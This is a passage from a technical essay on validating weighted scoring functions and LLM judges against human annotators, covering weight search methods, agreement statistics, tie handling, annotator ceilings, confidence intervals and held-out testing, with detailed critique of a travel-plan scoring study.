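On translation, the searched weights did worse than equal weights, mainly on measures the search had not optimised. Winata and colleagues searched for the weights that gave the highest Kendall's τ on individual translations. On the test measure closest to that, the two sets of weights performed about equally. The searched weights did worse at rating whole translation systems, where their correlation for Chinese to English was 0.900, compared with 0.935 for equal weights. A search maximises only the measure it is given, so designers should choose one that matches how they will use the score.

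The choice of Bayesian optimisation is also debatable. Winata and colleagues say that evaluating the agreement between scores and human ratings takes a lot of computation, but most of that computation goes into the criterion scores, which are computed only once. Testing new weights then takes only some multiplication and sorting. On the 510 summaries used for fitting, the slowest search took 647 seconds for 105 settings, or about six seconds each, and Bayesian optimisation's own calculations probably account for most of that time. Random search could have tested many thousands of settings in the same time.

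Winata and colleagues present the weights as interpretable, partly because the search often drops one of two highly correlated measures, such as ROUGE and ROUGE-L, which both count words shared with a reference answer. Which one it drops seems arbitrary. Across four question-answering data sets, the search kept only ROUGE-L on two, only ROUGE on one and both on the fourth. For questions about stories, it also gave weight to a score for the readability of computer code. It had only 150 answers to fit in that case, and tested 45 settings for more than 20 weights.

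### TripScore's function and judgements

The travel score by Qu and colleagues combines a gate with a grid search. It covers two kinds of request. In the first, users gave only destinations and a duration, and the researchers added preferences drawn from a fixed list. In the second, users wrote their requests freely. The total for a plan is

R = S_format + S_commonsense + w₃ × (soft average) + w₄ × (preference average).

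The first two terms form the gate. A plan with a format fault, such as a hotel that is not in the database, gets −3. A plan with a common-sense fault, such as a visit to a closed museum, gets 0. A plan that passes both checks gets 2 plus its quality score, so it always ranks above any plan that fails either check.

Seven soft criteria measure general quality. Rules score five of them, such as schedule density, which is the share of days with 4 to 10 hours of activities. An LLM rates the other two, famous landmarks and variety, from 1 to 5. Four more criteria measure how well a plan fits the preferences for budget, pace, type of attraction and physical effort. For free-form requests, a single LLM rating of how well the plan meets the request replaces these four.

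Three language models wrote plans for 3,000 requests, and the 1,468 pairs came from requests where both plans passed the gate. More than 60% of the pairs compared plans from GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The 203 experts were professional trip designers with at least two years' experience, and they judged plans for destinations they knew. They could choose either plan or reject both. The researchers took the majority verdict and dropped pairs without a majority for one plan. Because both plans in each pair had passed the gate, its terms cancel out, and the experts' choices provide no evidence about whether −3 and 0 are suitable penalties.

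### A grid of 133 million settings

Qu and colleagues searched 13 parameters. Each of the seven soft weights could be 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.7, and each of the four preference weights 0.2, 0.6 or 1.0. The multiplier w₃ had three possible values and w₄ had seven. The full grid has

5⁷ × 3⁴ × 3 × 7 = 132,890,625 settings.

This is feasible because the criterion scores are already available, and each setting needs only about a dozen multiplications per pair.

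Many of these settings are duplicates. The formula divides the soft weights by their sum, so multiplying them all by the same factor doesn't change the average. For example, seven weights of 0.2 give the same average as seven weights of 0.7. The same is true of the preference weights. For the two multipliers, only the ratio w₄/w₃ affects the ranking of valid plans. After removing exact duplicates, about 111 million settings remain. For free-form requests, only 1.4 million remain, because there is a single preference criterion and its weight cancels out.

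Ties are far more common than duplicates. With 1,468 pairs, the number of human choices a setting reproduces can take at most 1,469 values, so on average at least 75,000 distinct settings share each value. The settings won't be spread evenly across these values, and fewer may tie at the top, but a single best setting would be a coincidence. Qu and colleagues do not explain how they chose among tied settings.

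The next table gives the weights they selected and the share of the quality score that each criterion has once the multipliers are included.

| Criterion | Grid value | Share, minimal requests | Share, free-form requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule density | 0.7 | 22.7% | 10.4% |
| Nearby attractions grouped together | 0.7 | 22.7% | 10.4% |
| Few hotel changes | 0.5 | 16.2% | 7.4% |
| Good use of daytime | 0.4 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
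| No repeated attractions | 0.2 | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Variety of attractions | 0.2 | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Famous landmarks | 0.1 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Budget | 0.6 | 2.7% | – |
| Pace | 0.6 | 2.7% | – |
| Physical effort | 0.6 | 2.7% | – |
| Type of attraction | 0.2 | 0.9% | – |
| Meets the user's request | 1.0 | – | 58.3% |

The multiplier w₃ is 1.0 for both kinds of request, but w₄, which weights preferences, is 0.1 for minimal requests and 1.4 for free-form ones. Preferences therefore make up 9% of the score for minimal requests and 58% for free-form ones. The experts may have cared less about preferences that no traveller had expressed, or the rules may measure the fit to those preferences badly.

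A term with a small weight can still have a large influence on the ranking. When Qu and colleagues removed the four structured preferences from the score for minimal requests, the ranking of planning systems changed a lot (Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was 0.47). Removing schedule density, which has more than twice the combined weight of the four preferences, changed the ranking much less (τ = 0.85). The systems probably differed much more in how well they met the preferences than in schedule density.

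### Weights at the edge of the grid

Five of the 13 values chosen for minimal requests are the highest or lowest the grid allows. They are the weights on schedule density, grouping, landmarks and type of attraction, and the multiplier w₄. For free-form requests, w₄ is at the opposite end of its range. When a chosen value is at the end of its range, the best value may lie outside it. Only the ratios between the soft weights matter, and the grid limits these to seven to one. The chosen weights reach this limit, with 0.7 for schedule density and 0.1 for landmarks. The grid also has no zeros, so the search could not drop a useless criterion.

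Qu and colleagues respond that extending the range, for example down to 0.05, did not significantly improve agreement on the validation data. This example covers the low value of w₄ for minimal requests, but not what would happen if schedule density could go above 0.7 or w₄ above 1.4. With so few pairs, a modest improvement could also easily fail to reach significance.

Their sensitivity test is weaker than it appears. They set the multipliers (w₃, w₄) to (0.5, 0.05), (1, 0.1), (1.5, 0.15) and (2, 0.2), and report that agreement hardly changed. But w₄ is always a tenth of w₃, so each change multiplies all quality differences by the same number and cannot reverse the order of two valid plans. They also tested rescaling the soft and preference weights to add up to one, which changes nothing because the formula already divides by the sum. Only their temperature smoothing, which alters the weights'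 proportions, could have changed a verdict. A more informative test would change w₄ while holding w₃ fixed, or raise one soft weight at a time.

### Is grid search easier to interpret?

Qu and colleagues give two reasons for preferring grid search to a Bradley–Terry model, the first of which is accuracy. The searched weights matched 60.29% of the experts' majority choices, while a Bradley–Terry model that they say had the same 13 features matched 58.20%. Most of the LLM judges' accuracies in the same evaluation correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 213, so the test set probably had about 200 pairs, and the gap would be only four or five pairs. They report p = 0.003 for the difference but don't name the statistical test.

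The grid search also allowed only positive weights within fixed limits, which is a form of regularisation. Qu and colleagues do not say whether the Bradley–Terry model had a penalty or a ban on negative weights. If it had neither, the grid's limits may explain its lead better than its direct search for agreement does. A fair comparison would apply the same limits to both methods and include equal weights as a baseline.

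Their second reason is that grid search gives interpretable weights that people can audit and control. But a Bradley–Terry model with these criteria also gives one weight per criterion, which a designer can rescale into percentages like those in the table above. The grid's weights are easy to read because they are positive round numbers, but designers can get similar weights from a regression by forbidding negative values and rounding the result. They can also limit the range of each weight in either method.

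The grid's weights are harder to interpret in one respect. A logistic regression with a ridge penalty has a single best set of weights, and standard methods can estimate how uncertain each weight is. A grid search reports one winning set without showing the others that tied with it. Different methods can also produce quite different weights for the same criteria. In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2026), the language model Claude designed and weighted 36 features for judging how uncertain a claim is, and logistic regression on the same features produced very different weights.

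Designers could easily get the missing information from a grid search, since it has already tested every setting. For each weight, they can report the lowest and highest values among the settings that reproduce nearly as many choices as the best one. If the weight for schedule density in the travel score ranged from 0.2 to 0.7, readers could learn little about what the experts valued from its place at the top of the table.

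## Measuring agreement with the annotators

The weights selected by the grid search reproduced 60.29% of the travel experts' majority choices. This percentage is the travel score's pairwise agreement. Whether this figure is good depends on how often guessing would succeed, how the researchers treat ties, how consistently the experts chose and how many pairs the test contained.

### Correcting for chance

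Two raters can agree often just because one label is very common. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark for following instructions, LLM judges decided whether answers met individual requirements. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict 94.5% of the time. But about 90% of the requirements pass under any judge, so two judges would agree on about 85% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

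κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ is (0.945 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85), or about 0.63. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to several annotators. For each item, it takes the share of annotator pairings that agree. With three annotators, this is 1 if they are unanimous, 1/3 if they split two to one, and 0 if all three differ. In the travel study, Qu and colleagues report unanimity on 59.0% of the plan pairs and an average agreement between experts of 71.69%. It follows that the experts split two to one on about 38% and gave three different answers on about 3%:

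0.590 × 1 + 0.381 × 1/3 + 0.029 × 0 = 0.717.

Chance agreement is the sum of the squared frequencies of the labels. The reported Fleiss's kappa of 0.504 implies that chance agreement was about 0.43, since (0.717 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43) is about 0.50. Chance agreement can't be below 0.5 with only two options, so the experts must have used their third option, rejecting both plans, fairly often.

For two-way choices with the order of the outputs randomised, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa simplifies to 2 × agreement − 1. An agreement of 60.29% therefore gives a kappa of about 0.21.

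### Comparing rankings

Kendall's tau, which was used in tuning METEOR, is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. If a is the share ranked correctly and there are no ties, tau is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1, the same formula as for kappa. Qu and colleagues report a tau of 0.2026 alongside their 60.29% agreement, for which the formula gives 0.206. The small difference probably comes from the variant of tau they used. Tau puts the same evidence on a different scale, so it doesn't independently confirm the agreement figure.

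Spearman's correlation uses the distance between an item's two ranks. For n items with rank differences d_i,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose annotators rank five answers from A to E, and two scoring functions rank them as follows.

| Answer | Annotators | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 |

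Each function orders eight of the ten pairs correctly, so tau is 0.6 for both. The squared rank differences add up to 4 for function 1 and 6 for function 2, which gives Spearman correlations of 0.8 and 0.7. Function 2 has the lower correlation because it moves the best answer down two places, and squaring makes one large rank difference count more than several small ones with the same total.

Correlations from only a few items are very imprecise. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025) chose among three LLM judges of data-analysis reports by comparing each judge's ranking of five reports with the rankings of four annotators. On one data set, the average taus were 0.40, 0.45 and 0.55. Five reports make only ten pairs, so the winner's lead of 0.10 means that it agreed with each annotator on an average of half a pair more than the runner-up did. Each judge also ranked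 a different set of five reports, and some sets may have been harder to rank than others. However, the same judge came first on a second data set.

### Three ways to count a tie

A scoring function with many finely graded criteria rarely gives two outputs the same total. LLM judges that score each output separately often give ties, because they use few distinct scores. Researchers can count ties as errors, give them half credit or leave them out. Qu and colleagues had five LLMs score travel plans from 0 to 100. They report the LLMs' agreement with the experts both with ties counted as errors and with ties left out. The half-credit figures below follow from those two results.

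| LLM judge | Ties as errors | Half credit | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47.4% | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.2% | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2% | 59.4% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.6% | 59.2% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | 54.3% | 54.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks last if ties count as errors and first if they are excluded, because it tied about 30% of the pairs. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on 110 pairs, which is 51.64% of all 213 pairs and 60.77% of the 181 it did not tie.

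Giving ties half credit is the natural rule when someone will use the scores to choose between two outputs, because they would have to break a tie at random. Counting ties as errors makes a judge that gives tied scores look worse than one that guesses. Excluding ties rewards a judge for giving different scores only on easy pairs. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested judgements of search results. One model reached 93% accuracy with ties excluded, but most of its failures were ties between a good passage and a bad one.

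Asking for a direct comparison removes most ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of answers by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two directly. With separate scores, 59.8% of the pairs tied, and agreement with the reference labels was 75.2% excluding ties but 60.5% counting each tie as half an agreement. With direct comparisons, only 3.9% tied, and agreement was 81.1% excluding ties and 80.6% counting them as half. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of the tied answers apart, but its scores were too coarse to record the difference.

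Annotators can also declare ties, and most versions of tau give no credit for predicting them. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) illustrate this in *Ties Matter* with six translations that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets 14 of the 15 pairs right, including all six ties. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which breaks the six ties and gets nine pairs right. A tau that ignores ties is 0.78 for the first metric and a perfect 1 for the second. Deutsch and colleagues instead recommend the share of pairs ordered or tied correctly, which is 93% for the first and 60% for the second. To avoid penalising finely graded scores, they count two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold tuned to the human judgements. Designers of a fitted scoring function should set this threshold on the same data as the weights, not on the test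 pairs.

### Single outputs and whole systems

A function that often misjudges single pairs can still rank whole systems well. The video-scoring weights described earlier predicted only 62.6% of held-out votes, yet the resulting score put six video generators in the same order as the human votes did.

Averaging explains how this can happen. Suppose people prefer system A's answer to system B's in 70% of pairs, and a function reproduces each choice with a probability of 60%, whichever system won. It will choose A in

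0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%

of pairs. Over 1,000 pairs, A will finish ahead about 99% of the time. But now suppose the function favours long answers, and B writes long ones. It might reproduce half of the choices for A and five sixths of the choices for B. Pairwise agreement is still 60%, but the function chooses A in only 40% of pairs and ranks B first. More data will only make it more certain of the wrong order.

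Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared five LLM judges with human voters on 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes covering nine systems. The judges' kappas with the individual votes ranged from 0.05 to 0.30, and their taus with the human ranking of the systems ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of 0.27 and a tau of 0.89. A majority vote of all five judges had the same kappa but a tau of 0.78, because it put two more pairs of systems in the wrong order than Haiku did. GPT-6 Luna, the judge with the lowest tau, favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the human voters did. The kappas slightly understate agreement, because the researchers dropped human ties but kept the judges' ties as a separate label, so every tie by a judge counted as a disagreement.

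The results in *ComplexIF* are more reassuring. Its LLM judges ranked 14 models almost identically, with Spearman correlations of 0.97 to 0.98, although their kappas on single requirements were only 0.53 to 0.64. However, these figures measure agreement among LLMs, which may share biases that human annotators lack.

A correlation over all outputs can also hide poor choices among answers to the same request. In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Much of the overall correlation came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were bad. Picking the highest-scored answer gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picking would have given. Preference pairs avoid this problem because both outputs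 answer the same request. A designer should therefore report agreement on the system ranking to compare systems, and agreement within requests to choose among answers.

### Why two annotators' agreement is not the ceiling

Since annotators disagree with one another, no function can match all their judgements. The agreement between two annotators usually underestimates the highest agreement a function can reach, though researchers often treat it as the ceiling. Both annotators make mistakes, and a good function can avoid them. Averages and majority labels also contain less noise than single judgements, so a function can match them more closely. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) make this point with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*.

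For ratings, Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives the ceiling from reliability, the share of the variance in ratings that comes from true quality rather than error. Suppose the ratings have a total variance of 1 and one rater's reliability is 0.6, so the true scores have a variance of 0.6 and the errors 0.4. Two such raters correlate at 0.6 with each other. Averaging their ratings halves the error variance to 0.2, which raises the reliability to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. A function that matched the true scores exactly would correlate with this average at √0.75 ≈ 0.87, and one with errors as large as a single rater's would correlate at √(0.6 × 0.75) ≈ 0.67. A function that reaches 0.70 is thus above the 0.6 correlation between the two raters and about level with an additional human rater, but well below the ceiling of 0.87.

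A majority of annotators is easier to match than a single annotator, and some comparisons between LLM judges and people overlook this. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports that an LLM judge matched the majority of four annotators on 67.9% of outputs, while pairs of annotators agreed on 57.6% on average. That gap overstates the judge's advantage. The paper also gives a fairer comparison, in which the judge is still ahead but by less. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the average of all four annotators, while each annotator's scores had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.66 with the average of the other three.

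*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan et al., 2026) applies this matched comparison to three software-engineering benchmarks. It holds out each annotator in turn and compares that person's ratings with the median of the others'. Overall, the best LLM judge from each original study had lower agreement than the held-out humans. On some of the most disputed items, the judges appeared to do better than people, but on one benchmark, so did a held-out human put in the judge's place. Selecting items because certain annotators disagreed on them lowers those annotators' measured agreement, but not that of anyone whose ratings weren't used in the selection.

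### The ceiling for the travel score

Qu and colleagues say that their score reaches about 82.1% of the human ceiling. Their calculation uses experts' agreement with one another to estimate their accuracy against a true answer that nobody observes, an approach that *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) also takes. In their symmetric-noise model, each pair of plans has one true answer among K options. An expert gives it with probability r and otherwise picks one of the wrong options at random. Two experts agree if both are right or both make the same mistake:

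agreement = r² + (1 − r)² / (K − 1).

With three options and an agreement of 0.7169, r is 0.839. Now let m be the probability that the scoring function picks the true answer. It matches an expert if both are right or both make the same mistake, so

0.6029 = m × 0.839 + (1 − m) × 0.161 / 2.

This gives m = 0.689. Qu and colleagues divide 0.689 by 0.839 to get 82.1%.

A perfect function would have m = 1, so 0.839 is not a ceiling for m. It is one expert's estimated accuracy, which is also how often a perfect function would match a single expert's vote. The 82.1% therefore means that the function is about four fifths as accurate as a typical expert, and even this depends on two assumptions that don't fit the test.

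The test has two outcomes, not three, because Qu and colleagues dropped every pair without a majority for one plan. They also compared the function with majority labels, which are more accurate than the single votes in the formula. With two options, the same agreement of 0.7169 gives r = 0.829. A majority of three experts is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 0.923.

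The function's agreement with these labels is then

0.6029 = m × 0.923 + (1 − m) × 0.077,

which gives m = 0.622.

| | Published calculation | Two outcomes, majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one expert | 83.9% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy of the test labels | 83.9% | 92.3% |
| Corrected accuracy of the function | 68.9% | 62.2% |
| Accuracy from guessing | 33.3% | 50.0% |

The corrected accuracy falls to about 62%, only 12 points better than guessing. A perfect function would match 92% of the majority labels, and a fourth expert would match about 78%.

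The new calculation isn't exact either, because the 71.69% includes votes to reject both plans, and experts who chose between the plans may have agreed more often. But even with 80% agreement, the corrected accuracy would be 61%, so this hardly matters.

A more serious problem is that both versions treat every pair as equally difficult. In the earlier example with clear and contested pairs, two annotators agree on 71.3% of pairs, almost exactly as often as the travel experts did, but a function that always picked the more popular output matched only 82% of the majority labels. So the ceiling for the travel score could be anywhere from about 82% to 92%, depending on how the experts' disagreements were spread across the pairs.

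Qu and colleagues test their model by predicting how often all three experts agree. The predicted rate is 59.4% and the observed rate is 59.0%. Almost any model would pass this test, because with three votes per pair, the average agreement between experts nearly determines the unanimity rate. If no pair ever had three different answers, an average agreement of 71.69% would mean a unanimity rate of 57.5%, whatever the mix of easy and hard pairs. Repeat votes by the same experts would be a better test.

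### How many pairs were in the test

An agreement figure also needs a confidence interval. If a test has n independent pairs and the agreement is p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For the travel score, Qu and colleagues report an interval from 53.43% to 66.67%, and say that they obtained it from all 1,468 pairs. They used the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data with replacement and recalculates the agreement each time.

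The reported interval is far too wide for 1,468 pairs. At 60.3% agreement, the standard error would be 1.3 points and the interval would run from about 57.8% to 62.8%. The reported width is what a test of about 210 pairs would give.

This supports the earlier estimate of about 200 pairs from the LLM judges' accuracies. If ties count as errors, nine of those ten accuracies correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 213, and the tenth corresponds to a whole number out of 210. Only about one in 47 two-decimal percentages corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 213, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The travel score's accuracy of 60.29% equals 123/204, and the ends of its interval equal 109/204 and 136/204. The set of pairs counted probably differed slightly between methods.

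Related pairs can also widen an interval. If a function misjudges what one user wants, it may get every pair for that request wrong, so those pairs contain less information than the same number from different requests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the correction. Let s be 1 for a pair the function gets right and 0 otherwise, with mean s̄. Then

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

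where the sum covers every ordered combination of two different pairs from the same request. With six pairs per request and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the interval becomes √(1 + 5 × 0.1) = 1.22 times as wide.

The bootstrap can make the same correction by resampling whole requests with all their pairs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, handles grouped data this way. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas with six pairs in each of 200 groups, resampling by group widened the intervals by 11% to 27%. The travel score's reported interval is too wide for this correction to explain. It is about 2.6 times as wide as 1,468 independent pairs would give. Three models wrote the plans, so each request contributed at most three pairs, and even perfect correlation within requests would widen the interval only by a factor of √3,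 or about 1.7.

Resampling by request is unreliable when there are few requests. The 252 held-out preferences in the study of 3D scenes came from four descriptions, too few for a bootstrap to show how results would vary on new descriptions. Formulas based on the normal distribution are also unreliable for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against them below a few hundred data points and recommends Bayesian intervals, including for comparisons of two models on the same questions.

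### Testing a two-point lead

The travel score's interval excludes 50%, so the function almost certainly does better than guessing. It doesn't settle whether the grid search beat the Bradley–Terry model, which matched 58.20% of the choices. Two methods tested on the same pairs tend to succeed and fail together, so comparing their separate intervals would be too cautious. McNemar's test looks only at the pairs that exactly one method gets right. If b pairs favour one method and c the other, the statistic is

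χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in AI answers, uses this test to compare a judge trained on human preferences with a majority vote of eight judges without that training. The trained judge did better (χ² = 8.4, p = 0.0037 for labelled advertisements).

For the travel score, a lead of 2.09 points on about 204 pairs is about four pairs. In the most favourable case for the grid search, it got four pairs right that the Bradley–Terry model missed, and missed none that the model got right. An exact two-sided test would then give p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. If only the grid search was right on 20 pairs and only the model was right on 16, which is more realistic, p would be about 0.6. The reported p = 0.003 can't come from a paired test on this many pairs. It could come from a test on all 1,468 pairs, but that would include the pairs used for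 fitting. Testing 123 correct choices out of 204 against guessing also gives roughly p = 0.003, so the reported value may belong to a different comparison.

A much larger test would be necessary to confirm such a small lead. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for detecting a preference that differs from 50% by δ, with a 90% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level:

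n ≈ 2.63 / δ².

The grid search wins 20 of the 36 pairs that separate the two methods, or 55.6%, so δ is 0.056 and the test needs about 850 such pairs. Only 36 of every 204 pairs separate the methods, so the whole test would need about 4,800 pairs. Lee stresses that an inconclusive result from a smaller test is not evidence that two options are equally good. The grid search may be slightly better than the Bradley–Terry model, but this test is too small to show it.

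The comparison with LLM judges is just as close. Qu and colleagues also asked each LLM to compare the two plans directly. The next table compares these judges with the travel score when the same LLM rates the few criteria that need an LLM.

| LLM | Direct comparison | Travel score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 54.46% | 56.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.46% | 57.84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.22% | 60.29% |
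| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.09% | 61.22% |

The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, trails the main version of the travel score by 0.2 points, which is less than half a pair. When Gemini 3.1 Pro supplies the ratings, the travel score leads by about two pairs. The travel score is ahead in all four rows, which is mildly encouraging, but the rows share the same experts' choices and the same rule-based scores, so they are far from four independent tests.

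A better argument for Qu and colleagues' travel score is that it rates each plan only once, whereas ranking n plans by direct comparison takes on the order of n log n calls to an LLM judge.

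## Testing the weights on new items and against equal weights

Agreement with annotators is evidence for the weights only if it is measured on pairs that were not used to choose them. Some of the annotators' choices are slips or passing moods, and fitting adjusts the weights to reproduce these along with lasting preferences. Agreement on the fitting data therefore overstates how well the weights predict new choices.

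Suppose annotators decided every pair by tossing a coin, so there was nothing to learn. If there are twice as many pairs as criteria and weights can be negative, there is still an even chance that some set of weights reproduces every toss. (This follows from the count of regions given earlier for search methods.) A designer with 15 criteria and 30 such pairs could easily report 100% agreement, even though the same weights would match new tosses only half the time.

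Agreement drops less on new items when there are more pairs per weight. Liang and colleagues fitted about 1,070 task-level weights to 18,780 pairs of e-commerce texts. Their final weights match the preferences in 90.4% of those pairs, compared with 89.0% for weights fitted without the test pairs. In the study of 3D scenes, which fitted eight weights to 84 scenes, agreement fell by at least 4.6 points on new descriptions.

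### Splitting by request

Holding back a random fifth of the pairs isn't enough to test the weights on new items if each request has several pairs. Suppose annotators preferred answer A to B, B to C and A to C. Any weights that score A above B and B above C must also score A above C, so if the first two pairs are in the fitting data and the third is in the test, weights that fit the first two will automatically get the third right. Answers to the same request also share its peculiarities, such as a joke that made annotators ignore accuracy.

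Liang and colleagues drew their candidate pairs from the answers of seven model configurations, which gives up to 21 pairs per request. They divided the requests into five folds and kept all the pairs for a request in the same fold. They used only the four fitting folds to calculate the standard deviations for rescaling. Anything else a designer estimates from the data should also come from the fitting folds alone.

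### Choosing the penalty inside the loop

Researchers usually use the data to choose the strength of the penalty as well. In ordinary cross-validation, they try several strengths and keep the one with the highest held-out agreement. That figure is too optimistic to report as the quality of the weights, because picking the highest score favours strengths that did well partly by chance. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the strength without the pairs used to test the weights.

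*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol that designers could copy. The paper presents a method for drawing up criteria from preference pairs and checking how LLM judges apply them. To test how well a list of criteria predicts preferences, the researchers have the language model DeepSeek-V3 score both answers in 1,000 pairs from 0 to 10 on every criterion. They then use the score differences as inputs to a logistic regression with a ridge penalty.

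They then divide the pairs into five folds and set one aside. They choose the penalty by a second cross-validation within the other four, fit the weights on those four folds with that penalty, and test them on the fifth. They repeat this until each fold has been set aside once, so every pair is tested with weights and a penalty chosen without it. They use another 250 pairs from the same source as a further check. With eight candidate penalties and five inner folds, the procedure requires 5 × 8 × 5 + 5 = 205 regressions, which take little computation once the criterion scores exist. Designers with several pairs per request should also keep all pairs from the same request in the same fold, in both the inner and outer splits.

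PReMISE's own lists of 20 criteria averaged 66.5% accuracy across four data sets. Accuracy was 58.1% on HH-RLHF, a set of human choices between chatbot answers, and 80.4% on UltraFeedback, whose labels came from an AI model.

Choosing the criteria can leak information in the same way as choosing the penalty. Roy and colleagues keep only the criteria on which preferred answers usually score higher, using the same pairs from which they discovered the criteria. Cross-validated accuracy then rises to 68.5%. If the cross-validation includes some of those pairs, their labels have already helped to pick the criteria, and the figure is too high. The selection still seems to help, because on 3,000 separate pairs per data set, giving LLM judges the selected criteria instead of the original ones raised their average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%.

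Liang and colleagues, by contrast, chose their two penalties by trying 64 combinations on the test folds. They tuned the four rival methods by inner cross-validation, so the comparison slightly favours their own method.

A rough calculation puts this effect at about half a point. With 18,780 independent pairs, the standard error at 89% agreement is 0.23 points, and the best of 64 equally good settings with unrelated errors would look about 2.4 standard errors too good. Pairs from the same request are related, which raises the estimate somewhat, but the 64 settings make mostly the same mistakes, which lowers it. The method's 6.4-point lead over equal weights is too large to come from this effect. Its 0.4-point lead over fitting each task separately could, because a penalty of zero gives separate fits and was one of the options, so the best combination could not have scored lower than separate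 fitting.

### Leaving out systems and tasks

Testing the weights on new requests can miss a flaw if the same models answer them. Suppose annotators like one model's answers for their wit, which no criterion measures, and that model also uses many headings. The fitted weights will reward headings, which will work just as well on new requests because the same model is still witty and uses headings, but will fail on a model that uses headings without wit. To detect this, designers can take each model in turn, fit the weights on the pairs that don't include it, and test them on the pairs that do. With seven models, each round sets aside 6 of the 21 pairings.

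Liang and colleagues test the weights on requests and whole tasks left out of the fitting, but not on left-out models. They use the weights to rank 15 configurations, more than twice the number that produced the candidate pairs, so a test on left-out models would have been useful.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the correlations between ratings can change when new models write the answers. People rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The earlier HelpSteer data set used answers from a single model. With answers from stronger and more varied models, the correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50, probably because nearly all the new answers were coherent. The correlation with helpfulness also fell for verbosity, from 0.26 to 0.06, but rose for correctness, from 0.85 to 0.94. Weights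 fitted to the older ratings would probably give the new answers too much credit for verbosity. The researchers also changed the rating procedure between the two versions, so the new models may not explain the whole shift.

### Tuning on the benchmark that ranks you

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia used these ratings to train reward models that predict all five scores. They tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Their largest model ranked first with 92.0%, ahead of a model with 90.8%.

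Ranking answers requires one number per answer, so designers have to weight the five predicted scores or pick one of them. Training doesn't set these weights, because it fits each score to its own ratings. Designers could choose the weights on the validation part of HelpSteer2 and then run RewardBench once. If they tried many weights on RewardBench and kept the best, the benchmark would become part of the fitting data, and its score would no longer show how the model does on new pairs. Anyone comparing two models that are 1.2 points apart needs to know how the weights were chosen.

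With only five weights and almost 3,000 pairs, fitting to random noise would probably add little to the score. A bigger danger is fitting to the way the benchmark was built. If its rejected answers tend to be longer, for example, a negative weight on verbosity will raise the score, whether or not users want shorter answers. Testing on a different set of pairs would expose this. Wang and colleagues separately report results on Prior Sets, an optional part of RewardBench. Their top model scored 67.4% there, while a Cohere model it had beaten on the main ranking scored 78.2%. This shows how much a ranking can depend on the choice of pairs, though not that anyone tuned the weights on RewardBench.

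### Dawes's case for equal weights

A test on new items also needs a baseline, because unfitted weights may do just as well. In a classic psychology paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes compared regression weights with equal weights on standardised predictors. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcomes.

| Outcome | Cases | Predictors | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, same cases |
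|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

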